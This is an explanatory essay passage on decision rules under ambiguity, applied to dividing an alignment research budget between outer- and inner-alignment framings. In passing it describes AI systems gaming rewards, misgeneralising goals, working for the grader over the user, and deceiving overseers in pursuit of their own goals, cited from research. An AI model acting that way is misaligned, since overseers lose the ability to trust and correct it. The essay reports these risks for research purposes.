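# Decision rules for dividing money among rival framings of AI alignment

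## Dividing money among framings of alignment when their odds are unclear

AI alignment is the field of research on how to make AI systems do what people want, and keep doing it as the systems become more capable. Researchers agree on that aim far more than on what makes it hard to achieve. Some think the main danger comes from the measures of success that developers use to train a system. Others think it comes from the goals a system picks up during training, which may differ from anything its developers rewarded. A *framing* of alignment, or a *carving*, is a way of dividing the problem into parts that identifies the main danger and therefore the research that would reduce it.

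A funder with a fixed budget for alignment research has to decide how to divide it among rival framings of the problem. Nobody has trustworthy probabilities for these framings, so the funder can't treat the decision as an ordinary investment problem. Decision theorists and policy analysts have proposed several rules for such cases. Some maximise the average result under a best guess of the probabilities, while others guard against the worst case, limit regret, or look for a plan that does well enough in many scenarios. The rules differ on *hedging*, which means funding more than one framing so that no single mistake about framings wastes the whole budget.

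### Two framings

To train a modern AI system, developers choose a numerical measure of success, usually a reward to maximise or a loss to minimise, and a training algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well. On framing A, the danger lies in what training rewards. The measure is a proxy for what the developers want, and a system that optimises it hard can fail to achieve their real aim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of recommendation algorithms, which were intended to help people find things worth seeing but were measured by how long people spent on the platform. The algorithms increased that time by promoting polarising posts.

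*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the whole alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a system learns from. For example, a self-driving car might learn by imitating human drivers. On a wide road, drivers vary harmlessly in how they steer, and a model can improve its average score by predicting that variation more exactly. Rare hazards hardly affect the average, so a model can score better than another at imitation and still be far more likely to hit something. The paper proposes replacing the single measure with a large family of specific requirements, each with its own loss function, data and pass mark, and then testing the system on requirements held back from training. It calls this a problem of generalisation, but the system has to generalise from some of the developers' requirements to others. The approach still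 tries to state more fully what people want, and the paper leaves open how to choose requirements that capture it.

On framing B, the danger is that a system may learn goals that differ from what training rewarded, even when the reward was right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells a well-known toy case in which a video game agent is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin, which is what its designers want. The coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent learns to go there instead of learning to seek the coin. The mistake doesn't show until someone moves the coin. *AI Deception* (2025) uses two students to illustrate the difference between a faulty reward and a wrongly learned goal. One student copies homework because the grading rewards copying. The other has come to want an A+ for its own sake and cheats on the final exam to get it.

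The distinction goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper is concerned with trained models that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search among possible plans for those that score high on an objective they represent internally. *Outer alignment* (framing A) is the problem of matching the training objective to the programmers' intentions, and *inner alignment* (framing B) is the problem of matching the model's own objective to the training objective. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it might head for the doors or for the red objects, and its performance in training would have been the same in either case.

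Later writers have kept the division between outer and inner alignment but tied it less closely to learned optimisers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names two sources of misalignment. In "specification gaming", the reward or the training data give the system the wrong incentives. In "goal misgeneralization", several goals fit the training data equally well and the system learns an unintended one. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, loosens the tie somewhat further. It treats outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check.

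Not everyone accepts the division of alignment into inner and outer problems. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems*, a 2023 notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), presents Alex Turner's objection to a common strategy based on this division. In that strategy, researchers capture what people want in a loss function, train an AI on that function, and get the AI to care only about optimising it. Turner argues that every step introduces either a serious difficulty that researchers could have avoided or an unnecessary assumption.

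Taken literally, the two framings do not exclude each other. Developers can reward the wrong thing, and the system can then misgeneralise from it. The DeepMind researchers argue that the outcome they fear most, a system that knowingly pursues a long-term goal of its own and deceives its overseers, requires both failures and an advance in capability. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that safety requires solving both problems unless developers can prevent learned optimisers from arising. So "framing A is correct" can hardly mean that learned goals never misgeneralise.

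For a funder, the phrase can mean something narrower. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defends the split between specification and generalisation because it helps people decide where to focus, since the technical solutions on the two sides tend to look very different. Work on framing A includes building better graders (the people or programs that score a system's output) and *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising work too complex for a person to check unaided. Work on framing B includes interpretability, which examines a model's internal computations, and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. The sorting is rough, since a tool that reveals a model's reasoning also helps with oversight.

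Here, "A is correct" means that work on A lowers the danger and work on B does little, and "B is correct" means the reverse. For example, if systems reliably take on whatever goal their graders reward, and the graders are faulty, then better graders would fix the problem, while research on how goals form would only confirm that the system had learned the wrong goal. If systems instead pick up stray goals however good the grading is, even a flawless grader would help little.

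### Acts, states and outcomes

*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) describes the standard table that decision theorists use to set out choices like the funder's. Each row is an *act*, something the decision-maker could do. Each column is a *state*, a way the world could be that the decision-maker doesn't control. Each cell holds the *outcome* of that act in that state. At a roulette table, the acts are the possible bets, the states are the slots where the ball can land, and the outcomes are wins and losses. For the funder, the acts are ways of splitting the budget, the states are "A is correct" and "B is correct", and the outcomes are better or worse prospects for advanced AI.

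The states in the columns must cover every possibility that matters, and the usual theory also requires them to be independent of the acts. Independence is fairly safe to assume here, because a grant to interpretability researchers may produce evidence about which framing is correct but doesn't affect which one is correct.

Helgeson uses a study of Boston's water supply to show a drawback of having only two columns. The planners divide all future climates into "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". Experts can judge the odds of two broad states more credibly than the odds of hundreds of detailed ones, but "Too Dry" covers many different climates, and no single figure describes how the reservoirs would perform in all of them. "A is correct" is similarly broad. It includes worlds where a modest improvement in graders would be enough and worlds where nobody can write an adequate measure.

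Once the table is complete, orthodox theory also requires a single probability for each state. Much of the argument about hedging is about whether a funder has to supply one.

### Risk and ambiguity

*Risk* is uncertainty in which the probabilities are known or agreed, as with a fair roulette wheel. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty in which the evidence does not determine a single probability for each possibility. The evidence may be thin, unreliable or conflicting. The economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference in 1961 with a thought experiment about an urn.

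The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion, so there could be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. Someone draws one ball at random. In the version on EconPort, an online economics handbook, a winning bet pays $100 and a losing bet pays nothing. The experiment has two pairs of bets.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | exactly 1/3 |
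| II | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | exactly 2/3 |

Many people choose I over II, and many of the same people choose IV over III. Each choice looks sensible on its own because it takes the bet whose odds are known, but no single set of probabilities fits both. If R, B and Y are a person's probabilities of red, black and yellow, someone who prefers I to II because it is more likely to win must think that R is greater than B. Someone who prefers IV to III for the same reason must think that B + Y is greater than R + Y. Subtracting Y from both sides makes B greater than R, which contradicts the first choice.

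Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the pattern. A cautious person may value a second $100 less than the first, but every bet here pays either $100 or nothing, so anyone who prefers $100 to nothing and holds one probability for each colour should choose the bet more likely to win. Expecting few black balls does not explain the pattern either. Nothing favours black over yellow, so the natural best guess for black is 1/3, the same as for red. People who would give that guess if pressed may still take into account how little evidence supports it.

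In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people make these choices deliberately. The choices violate Leonard Savage's axioms for consistent choice, which imply that a rational person acts as if every event had one definite probability. Ellsberg held that these people have no wish to follow the axioms in such cases, and that their behaviour is still orderly. They do not actually expect the worst, but they act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates imply.

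The pattern is not universal. Crockett, Izhakian and Jamison, in *Ellsberg's Hidden Paradox*, tested both this three-colour urn and Ellsberg's two-urn, two-colour version. In both, they found that people avoid ambiguity when a gain is likely and mildly seek it when a gain is unlikely, though both tendencies were much weaker with the three-colour urn. The logical point still holds, because it needs only someone who makes the two choices for good reasons, but the urn is weaker evidence of how people generally behave than its fame suggests.

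A common way to represent ambiguity is to use many probability assignments instead of one. A *prior* is an assignment of probabilities that a person holds before seeing further evidence, and a *set of priors* contains all the assignments that a decision-maker considers reasonable. For Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red is 1/3 in every prior, while the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 and yellow has the remainder. Under pure risk, the set contains only one prior. Some theorists also weight the priors by plausibility, but the urn can be described without weights.

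The odds on framings of alignment look more like the odds of drawing a black ball than a red one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports little scientific consensus on how hard alignment is, and quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty could lie anywhere from very easy to impossible. When researchers do give figures, they tend to be personal estimates for related but different questions. Early in 2024 Hubinger gave a 20–25% chance that one route to inner misalignment, heavy training on long-term tasks in the real world, would prove catastrophic. He gave 5–10% to another, in which a model becomes misaligned merely from learning to predict text, and by late 2025 had lowered that figure to 1–5%. These are one well-placed researcher's judgements about particular threats, and they do not give the probability that money would do more good spent on B than on A. Hubinger's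 essay also maintains that the hard versions of both problems had yet to appear. If so, the most telling evidence was still missing.

Newer evidence does not always separate the framings either. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that omitted safety training. At each stage, they trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The more the copies' code differed in line with the grader's supposed preferences, the more the model was working for the grader. This difference tended to grow during training, which is worrying under either framing. With an imperfect grader, such a model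 may produce what looks correct instead of what is correct, which is framing A's concern. Even with a perfect grader, as Højmark and colleagues point out, it could go wrong wherever grading is absent, which is framing B's concern. The experiment could therefore make a funder more alarmed without helping them decide how to divide the budget.

Under ambiguity, the decision table is settled and only the probabilities of its columns are in doubt. Planners use a broader term, *deep uncertainty*, for cases where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the model of the system, or the value of the outcomes. Helgeson's definition also includes doubt about which actions are or will be available. Climate adaptation is the standard example. Alignment arguably qualifies too, since Turner disputes how the problem is structured and would still do so if everyone agreed on the odds.

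### The two-framing example

Applying each decision rule to the same invented problem allows a fair comparison. A funder must divide one budget between research on framing A and framing B. Exactly one framing is correct, which leaves out the possibility that both are right or both wrong. A "good outcome" means highly capable AI arrives without a catastrophe from misalignment.

Let x be the share of the budget that goes to A, so that 1 − x goes to B. The chance of a good outcome is then:

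- if A is correct, 0.50 + 0.40 r(x)
- if B is correct, 0.20 + 0.20 r(1 − x)

The function r converts a share of the budget into a share of the progress that the whole budget could buy. It has two versions. With straight-line returns, r(x) = x, and every dollar achieves as much as the one before. With diminishing returns, r(x) is the square root of x, so the first quarter of the budget buys half of the available progress. Diminishing returns would be a natural assumption if the best projects received money first.

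| Share to A | A correct, straight-line | A correct, diminishing | B correct, straight-line | B correct, diminishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All these numbers are made up, and they may well be too optimistic. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, expects better graders and fixes for "reward hacks" (ways of earning reward without doing the task) to help for the next few generations of models. But in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A funder who shared that view would probably want a number below 0.90 in the bottom row.

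The figures are deliberately unequal. Spending the whole budget on the correct framing raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.40 if A is correct, but by only 0.20 if B is correct. A good outcome is also less likely if B is correct, however the funder splits the money, because its chance is then at most 0.40, compared with at least 0.50 if A is correct. The formulas also assume that work on the wrong framing has no effect, rather than a small one.

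An outcome is either good or not, so the funder is like someone betting on Ellsberg's urn for $100 or nothing. Ordinary risk aversion therefore doesn't affect the choice. If the funder could give each framing a single probability, they would only need to compare the overall chance of a good outcome under each way of dividing the money.

The remaining quantity is p, the probability that A is correct. The probability that B is correct is 1 − p. The funder's best single guess for p is 0.5, but the funder regards every value from 0.25 to 0.75 as reasonable. This range is the set of priors. An urn with the same odds would hold 100 balls, with 25 marked A, 25 marked B, and the other 50 marked A or B in an unknown proportion.

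## Maximising expected value with one probability per framing

The *expected value* of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a single probability. A funder who maximises it assigns a probability to framing A being correct, calculates the overall chance of a good outcome under every split of the budget, and picks the split with the highest chance. Defenders of this approach usually call themselves Bayesians. They treat a probability as a measure of someone's confidence, so they can assign one even to a question that arises only once, such as which framing is correct.

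The Bayesian argument is that a funder has to divide the budget somehow, and any division favours some framings over others. A funder who divides it by instinct still gives the framings weights, without knowing what they are. Once the funder states the weights, colleagues can ask what supports them, and everyone can work out how much a given piece of evidence should change them.

At least one funder of AI safety already works in roughly this way. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators advised the investor Jaan Tallinn on that year's grants. For each application, they entered a curve showing how much good further money would do, and they adjusted the curves as they talked. The round produced $34.33 million in recommendations. The fund planned to run the process again for 2026 and expected to distribute $20–40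 million. However, the evaluators rate organisations, so their opinions about the framings affect the curves but aren't recorded as separate numbers.

### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage gave the argument for single probabilities its mathematical form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from people's preferences among acts, without assuming that they have probabilities in their heads, and listed seven axioms that a rational person's preferences should obey. He proved that anyone who obeys them chooses as if maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability for each event and a utility for each outcome. The person ranks act f at least as high as act g exactly when E[u(f)] ≥ E[u(g)], where u is the utility of an outcome and E is the average under those probabilities. For the funder, expected utility is the overall chance of a good outcome.

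Most of the axioms are undemanding. The person can rank any two acts, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. If they prefer one prize to another, they do so in every state. Which of two events they would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. They aren't indifferent among all outcomes, and a strict preference between acts remains when an outcome changes in a small enough set of states. The final axiom is technical and covers acts with infinitely many outcomes. The requirement to rank every pair is more demanding than it looks. Pawitan and Lee (2021) point out in *On rereading Savage* that people may have no explicit preference between acts they have barely thought about, though Savage advised against a theory that allowed such gaps.

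The remaining axiom, the *sure-thing principle*, causes most of the trouble. Pawitan and Lee explain it with four bets on a race between three horses.

| Bet | Pays $100 if the winner is | Result if horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|
| f | horse 1 | nothing |
| g | horse 2 | nothing |
| f′ | horse 1 or horse 3 | $100 |
| g′ | horse 2 or horse 3 | $100 |

Under this axiom, anyone who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′. If horse 3 wins, f pays the same as g, and f′ pays the same as g′, so horse 3 gives no reason to prefer either bet in a pair. The two choices are otherwise identical. With red, black and yellow balls in place of the horses, these are the four bets on Ellsberg's urn, where people commonly make choices that violate the axiom.

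Savage defended the principle with a story about a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and would also buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy. Few people would disagree, but Pawitan and Lee observe that the businessman is comparing two acts, while the axiom relates four. His story better illustrates *dominance*, the rule that an act is better if it does better in every state. Ellsberg's bettors never break that rule, because neither bet in a pair does better for every colour. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that the sure-thing principle is equivalent to a dominance condition, but one stronger than basic dominance. Someone can therefore accept the businessman's reasoning and still doubt the axiom, and whether that is irrational remains in dispute.

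The decision table could have a third column for worlds where neither framing is correct and no split makes any difference. Under the principle, a funder could leave that column out when comparing splits, however likely those worlds were.

The theorem does not supply the probabilities, since a funder can satisfy the axioms whether they are 90% or 10% sure of A. The derived probabilities also need not be what the funder believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* raises this possibility but concludes that real beliefs are still the best explanation of why the numbers fit. The claim that every funder already weighs the framings also needs qualifying. A single split will nearly always match some probability, but only the axioms guarantee that the same probability will match the funder's next choice.

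### The best split in the two-framing example

In the two-framing example, where p is the probability of A, call the most that the budget could add under a framing the *stake* on it: 0.40 for A and 0.20 for B. With straight-line returns, a share x for A adds 0.40px to the overall chance, and the rest of the budget adds 0.20(1 − p)(1 − x). Moving the whole budget from B to A therefore changes the chance by

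0.40p − 0.20(1 − p) = 0.60p − 0.20,

and moving part of it changes the chance in proportion. The figure is positive whenever p is above 1/3, so above that point all the money goes to A, and below it all goes to B. At the funder's best guess of 0.5 the split is 100/0, which gives a 55% chance of a good outcome. An even split gives 50%, and giving everything to B gives 45%.

The threshold is 1/3 because the stake on A is twice the stake on B. If p were 0.4, A would receive the whole budget even though B would be more likely to be correct. In the example, the world's prospects before any spending are better if A is correct (0.50) than if B is (0.20), but this does not affect the decision because no split of the budget changes those figures.

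With diminishing returns, the funder maximises 0.40p√x + 0.20(1 − p)√(1 − x). At the best split, the last dollar for A does as much expected good as the last dollar for B. Otherwise the funder could gain by moving a dollar across. Setting the two rates equal gives

x / (1 − x) = [0.40p / 0.20(1 − p)]².

Each framing's share is proportional to the square of the product of its probability and stake. At p = 0.5, the products are 0.20 and 0.10, so their squares have a ratio of 4 to 1 and the split is 80/20. This split gives a 57.4% chance of a good outcome, compared with 55% for giving everything to A and 56.2% for an even split.

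So a funder who is not cautious at all, with a single probability for each framing, still hedges, because the first dollars for B fund its best projects while the last dollars for A fund A's weakest ones. Even at p = 0.75, B receives about 3% of the budget.

The formula can also be used to find the probability that would justify a given split. An even split is best only when p is 1/3, which makes B twice as likely as A. A funder who splits evenly to stay neutral is therefore acting on a fairly definite opinion, which gives some force to the Bayesian complaint about unstated weights. Stating the probability also lets the funder work out how new evidence should change the split. Suppose the funder starts with p at 0.5 and then sees an experimental result that was twice as likely if B is correct as if A is. By Bayes' rule, p falls to 1/3, and the best split moves from 80/20 to 50/50.

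How much to hedge depends on how fast returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that a research field should show roughly logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources adds about the same benefit. This assumes a field with many separate problems, whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and has little to do with their value. If researchers solve the easier problems first, each tenfold step up in difficulty takes about ten times the resources of the previous step and yields about the same benefit. If returns were logarithmic instead of following a square root, the best shares would be proportional to probability times stake rather than to its square, and the split at p = 0.5 would be 67/33 instead of 80/20. Cotton-Barratt warns that the pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or where one discovery is worth far more than the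 next. Alignment could be such a field, so neither split is very reliable as an exact figure.

### Giving everything to one recipient

The 100/0 result has a well-known counterpart in charity. Landsburg (1997) argues in *Giving your all*, a column in *Slate*, that people who care about the recipients should give to only one charity. A donor who sends $100 to the aid organisation CARE instead of the American Cancer Society has judged that CARE will do more good with it. The gift is too small to change what CARE needs, so the same judgement applies to the next $100. Being unsure which charity is better is no reason to split, because the donor's best guess already accounts for that doubt. Landsburg also imagines the donor hearing that a stranger has just given $100 to CARE. Few donors would then switch to the cancer charity, so their own earlier gift shouldn't make them switch either.

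The argument relies on the gift being small. A small gift barely changes how much good each charity does per extra dollar, so all of it should go to the charity where that rate is highest. A large gift changes the rates. Kuhn, in *How many causes should you give to?*, contrasts a $200,000 donation to UNICEF, which could just buy more textbooks, with the same donation to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, where it would have covered a full year's operations. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, likewise finds the reasons for splitting most persuasive for large grant-making institutions. The same concern applies to a major funder of alignment research, whose grants can make up much of a small research group's spending.

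Small donors can create the same problem together. In Kuhn's example, 100 donors have $1,000 each, and the best split of the total is $70,000 for one charity and $30,000 for another. If every donor gives to whichever charity looks better at the time, the first receives everything. They could reach the best split by each giving $700 to the first and $300 to the second, or by watching where the others' money goes. An alignment funder should therefore apply the 80/20 calculation to the money in the whole field. If other funders already heavily favour A, the funder might do best to give only to B.

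Projects can also be worth more together than apart. A participant in the online discussion *On charities and linear utility* accepted this as an exception to the rule of giving to one charity, but thought it too rare for most individuals to worry about. It may be less rare in alignment, where Hubinger and colleagues held in 2019 that safety could require solving both the outer and the inner problem. Suppose the benefit depends on progress on A multiplied by progress on B, and progress on each is proportional to its funding. If A gets a share x of the money and B gets the rest, the benefit is largest when x(1 − x) is largest, which is at an even split, and the funder doesn't need probabilities for the framings. This cannot happen in the two-framing example, which assumes that exactly one framing is correct.

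All-or-nothing projects cause a different difficulty. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a farmer who needs to clear a rock that takes two people to lift. The first worker achieves nothing alone, and if the farmer judged by that result, he would never hire a second. Charity evaluators make the same mistake, they argue, when they expect the next dollar to do about as much as the last one. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and then ended within a generation, once a large enough minority had abandoned it. Just before then, the return on a campaign against it would have looked poor. A new alignment method might similarly show no results until a team can test it on a large model. A funder maximising expected value can handle such cases by comparing whole plans instead of single dollars, and a minimum project size may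 then be a reason to concentrate funding. But Côté and Steuwer doubt that donors often have the information to do this well.

Some reasons for splitting do not depend on the shape of returns. The EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* notes that donors to several charities find it easier to learn about each one, which helps with later decisions. Kuhn adds that small organisations need predictable income, and a donor who funds only their top choice will withdraw everything when that choice changes.

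### Funding each option by its chance of being best

Many people feel that a framing with a 50% chance of being correct should get about 50% of the money. *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving*, a post on the same forum, formalises this intuition. The donor lists the plausible models of the world, finds the best allocation under each, and averages those allocations, weighting each model by its probability. If returns are linear, every option receives a share equal to its probability of being best.

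In the two-framing example, the best allocation is 100/0 if A is correct and 0/100 if B is correct, so at p = 0.5 the procedure gives 50/50. With linear returns, this is five percentage points worse than giving everything to A. With diminishing returns, it is about one point worse than 80/20. The calculation doesn't include the stakes, so B would still get half even if the whole budget could add only 0.01 when B is correct.

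Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages charitable giving, explains the loss with two lottery tickets in *Should you only donate to one charity*. One ticket wins 60% of the time and the other 50%, so all the money should go on the first. This reasoning works when the prizes are equal. Giving What We Can also advises backing the charity with the highest chance of being best, which can be wrong when the payoffs differ. At p = 0.4, following that advice would mean giving the whole budget to B, although A has the larger expected gain (0.16 against 0.12).

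The result of the averaging procedure also depends on which uncertainty the funder averages over. Suppose the funder treats p as the unknown, with every value from 0.25 to 0.75 equally likely, and finds the best straight-line allocation for each. A is the better choice whenever p is above 1/3, which covers five-sixths of the range, so the split becomes 83/17, even though only the description of the funder's beliefs has changed. The post's author admits that the choice of what to average over is fairly arbitrary, and told a commenter that the rule doesn't maximise anything, because its last step is an average. The practical defence of the rule is that when small errors in the inputs can reverse the best answer, averaging over the plausible answers keeps any one error from determining the whole allocation.

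Matching each framing's share of the money to its probability maximises expected value in one case, where returns are logarithmic and the stakes are equal. A funder who finds the 50/50 split attractive may be assuming both conditions without noticing.

### Invented probabilities

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows p. In an interview quoted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, Alexander Berger of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) considers how to divide money between farm animals and people. On some views, a day of a chicken's suffering counts about as much as a day of a human's, and on others it counts for nothing. Berger says that putting probabilities on those views and multiplying is a chaotic process that tends to end with either all the money going to chickens or none. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that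 people who pick numbers "out of a hat" should never go to 0% or 100%. The alignment funder has the same problem because, with straight-line returns, a p of 0.34 sends everything to A and a p of 0.32 sends everything to B, and no evidence about the framings is good enough to distinguish between those figures.

Bayesians can use a bet to find out what probability a person assigns to an event. In the version that Pawitan and Lee describe, the person names a price for a bet that pays $100 if the event happens, and an opponent then decides who buys the bet and who sells it. Someone who thinks the event has a 25% chance should name $25, because if they named $10, they might have to sell for $10 a bet they value at $25. The method assumes that people have an exact price in mind, an assumption Pawitan and Lee call a mathematical convenience. The funder might hesitate over any price between $25 and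 $75. It is also unclear who could settle a bet on which framing was correct.

One Bayesian reply is to check how much the value of p matters. The table shows the best split for several values of p, and what the funder would lose by keeping the split chosen for p = 0.5. Losses are percentage-point reductions in the chance of a good outcome.

| Probability of A | Best share to A, straight-line | Loss from keeping 100/0 | Best share to A, diminishing | Loss from keeping 80/20 |
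|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 5.0 | 31% | 2.4 |
| 1/3 | any | 0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 0 | 97% | 1.3 |

This partly answers Berger's complaint. The straight-line split jumps from one extreme to the other at 1/3, but all splits are equally good there, and a funder who gave everything to A when p should have been 0.32 would lose less than one point. With diminishing returns the split changes gradually, and a wrong guess within the range lowers the result by at most 2.4 points. Whether that is small depends on what else the funder could do to improve the odds of avoiding a catastrophe. Sensitivity analysis can also show that the choice of p matters a great deal, and in that case expected value gives no further help in choosing p.

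A second reply is to average the judgements of several experts. If three experts put p at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, the average is 0.50, and the split is 80/20 with diminishing returns. The funder could instead let each expert divide a third of the budget as that expert thinks best, which would give about 69/31, but this averages the decisions rather than the beliefs, much as the forum proposal does. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did some of each in 2025. A "Synthetic Mean Recommender" made grants from the average of all the evaluators' curves, accounting for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million, and the rest came from the evaluators' own tracks. Averaging tempers extreme opinions but adds no evidence, and alignment researchers who have read the same few experiments may all be wrong in the same direction.

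The most ambitious reply is to give p its own probability distribution, a *prior over priors*. The funder might think that p is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, or that every value in between is equally likely. But the overall chance of a good outcome changes linearly with p, so only the average of the distribution affects the choice. Both distributions average 0.50, so they lead to the same 100/0 or 80/20 split as a firm 0.50 would. Before it abandons maximising, *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* makes the same point that adding a layer of uncertainty over models does not change the best allocation.

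The spread of a prior over priors does affect learning. Imagine an urn that holds either 25 or 75 balls marked A out of 100, with equal chances. Drawing one ball marked A and putting it back should raise the probability of A on the next draw from 0.50 to 0.625. If the urn were known to hold exactly 50, the same draw should leave the probability at 0.50. For a single decision, though, the best bet is the same for both urns, so no prior over priors will give a funder a reason to hedge more on a guessed 0.50 than on a well-supported 0.50.

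## Maximin and ambiguity-averse rules

Unlike expected value, several rules treat a guessed probability of 0.50 differently from a well-supported one, because they give extra weight to the possibilities in which an option does badly. The most extreme rule counts only the worst state, while the mildest has the funder take an average weighted towards the bad cases.

### Maximin

The harshest rule, *maximin*, goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. It gives each act a the value

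min over s of u(a, s),

where u(a, s) is the value of the act's outcome in state s, and then picks the act with the highest value. Probabilities play no part. Wald recommended the rule in 1950 for experimenters who have no prior distribution or do not know it. Computer scientists reason in a similar way when they choose an algorithm for its worst-case performance, a parallel drawn in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016).

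Taken literally, maximin can't rank the splits in the two-framing example, because every split leaves some chance of catastrophe and so has the same worst outcome. The rule gives an answer only if the funder applies it to the chance of a good outcome in each state. For every split, that chance is lower if B is correct, so the funder should give B everything, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of a good outcome.

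Maximin also recommends a 0/100 split, with nothing for A and everything for B, when returns diminish, but the split is harder to defend in that case. Moving a fifth of the budget to A would raise the chance of a good outcome by 18 percentage points if A is correct and lower it by two points if B is correct. A maximin funder would reject this move no matter how likely A is to be correct.

### Maxmin expected utility

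A less severe rule lets the funder use what they know about the probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that they published in a journal in 1989, start from a version of Ellsberg's experiment with two urns. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People often prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that someone with too little information to form one prior for the second urn considers a whole set of priors, and values each bet by its lowest expected utility across that set. In symbols, the value of an act a is

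min over P in C of E_P[u(a)],

where C is the set of priors and E_P is the average under the prior P. If C contains a single prior, this is ordinary expected value. If C contains every possible prior, including certainty that B is correct, it is maximin.

Like Savage, Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their rule from axioms about preferences. They describe acts f and g and mixtures of them. The mixture αf + (1 − α)g yields, in every state, what f yields there with probability α and what g yields with probability 1 − α. The standard *independence axiom* requires that someone who prefers f to g still prefers it after mixing both acts with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging, since the third act might do well exactly where g does badly. They keep the requirement only for third acts that yield the same in every state, which cannot offset anything. They then add an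 axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, that expresses a taste for hedging:

if f and g are equally good, then αf + (1 − α)g is at least as good as f, for every α between 0 and 1.

The second urn shows why someone might accept this. A bet on black may seem as good as a bet on red, but the chance of winning either is unknown. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour makes the chance of winning exactly 1/2, whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone who obeys these two axioms, along with standard ones such as being able to rank any two acts, chooses as if maximising the lowest expected utility over some set of priors. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent among all acts.

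If returns are linear, dividing the budget is a mixture in this sense, because in each state an even split gives a chance of success halfway between those of all-A and all-B. A funder who thinks all-A and all-B are equally good will therefore consider every split at least as good as either.

The next table applies the rule to the two-framing example with straight-line returns. It shows the overall chance of a good outcome at each end of the funder's range for p, the probability of A. The last two columns show how many percentage points of that chance come from the money.

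| Share to A | Chance if p = 0.25 | Chance if p = 0.75 | Gain if p = 0.25 | Gain if p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5% | 47.5% | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 1/3 | 40.8% | 55.8% | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 1/2 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 72.5% | 10.0 | 30.0 |

The chance is lower at p = 0.25 for every split, because that prior gives the bleaker framing, B, its highest probability. The funder therefore acts as if p were 0.25. This is below 1/3, the threshold at which expected value switches from B to A, so B receives the whole budget. With diminishing returns, the funder uses the expected-value formula with p = 0.25. The squared products of probability and stake for A and B are in the ratio 4 to 9, so A receives 4/13 of the money, or about 31%.

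The upper end of the range does not affect either answer. A funder who thought p lay between 0.25 and 0.26 would choose the same splits as one whose range ran from 0.25 to 0.99.

### Why caution can mean concentration

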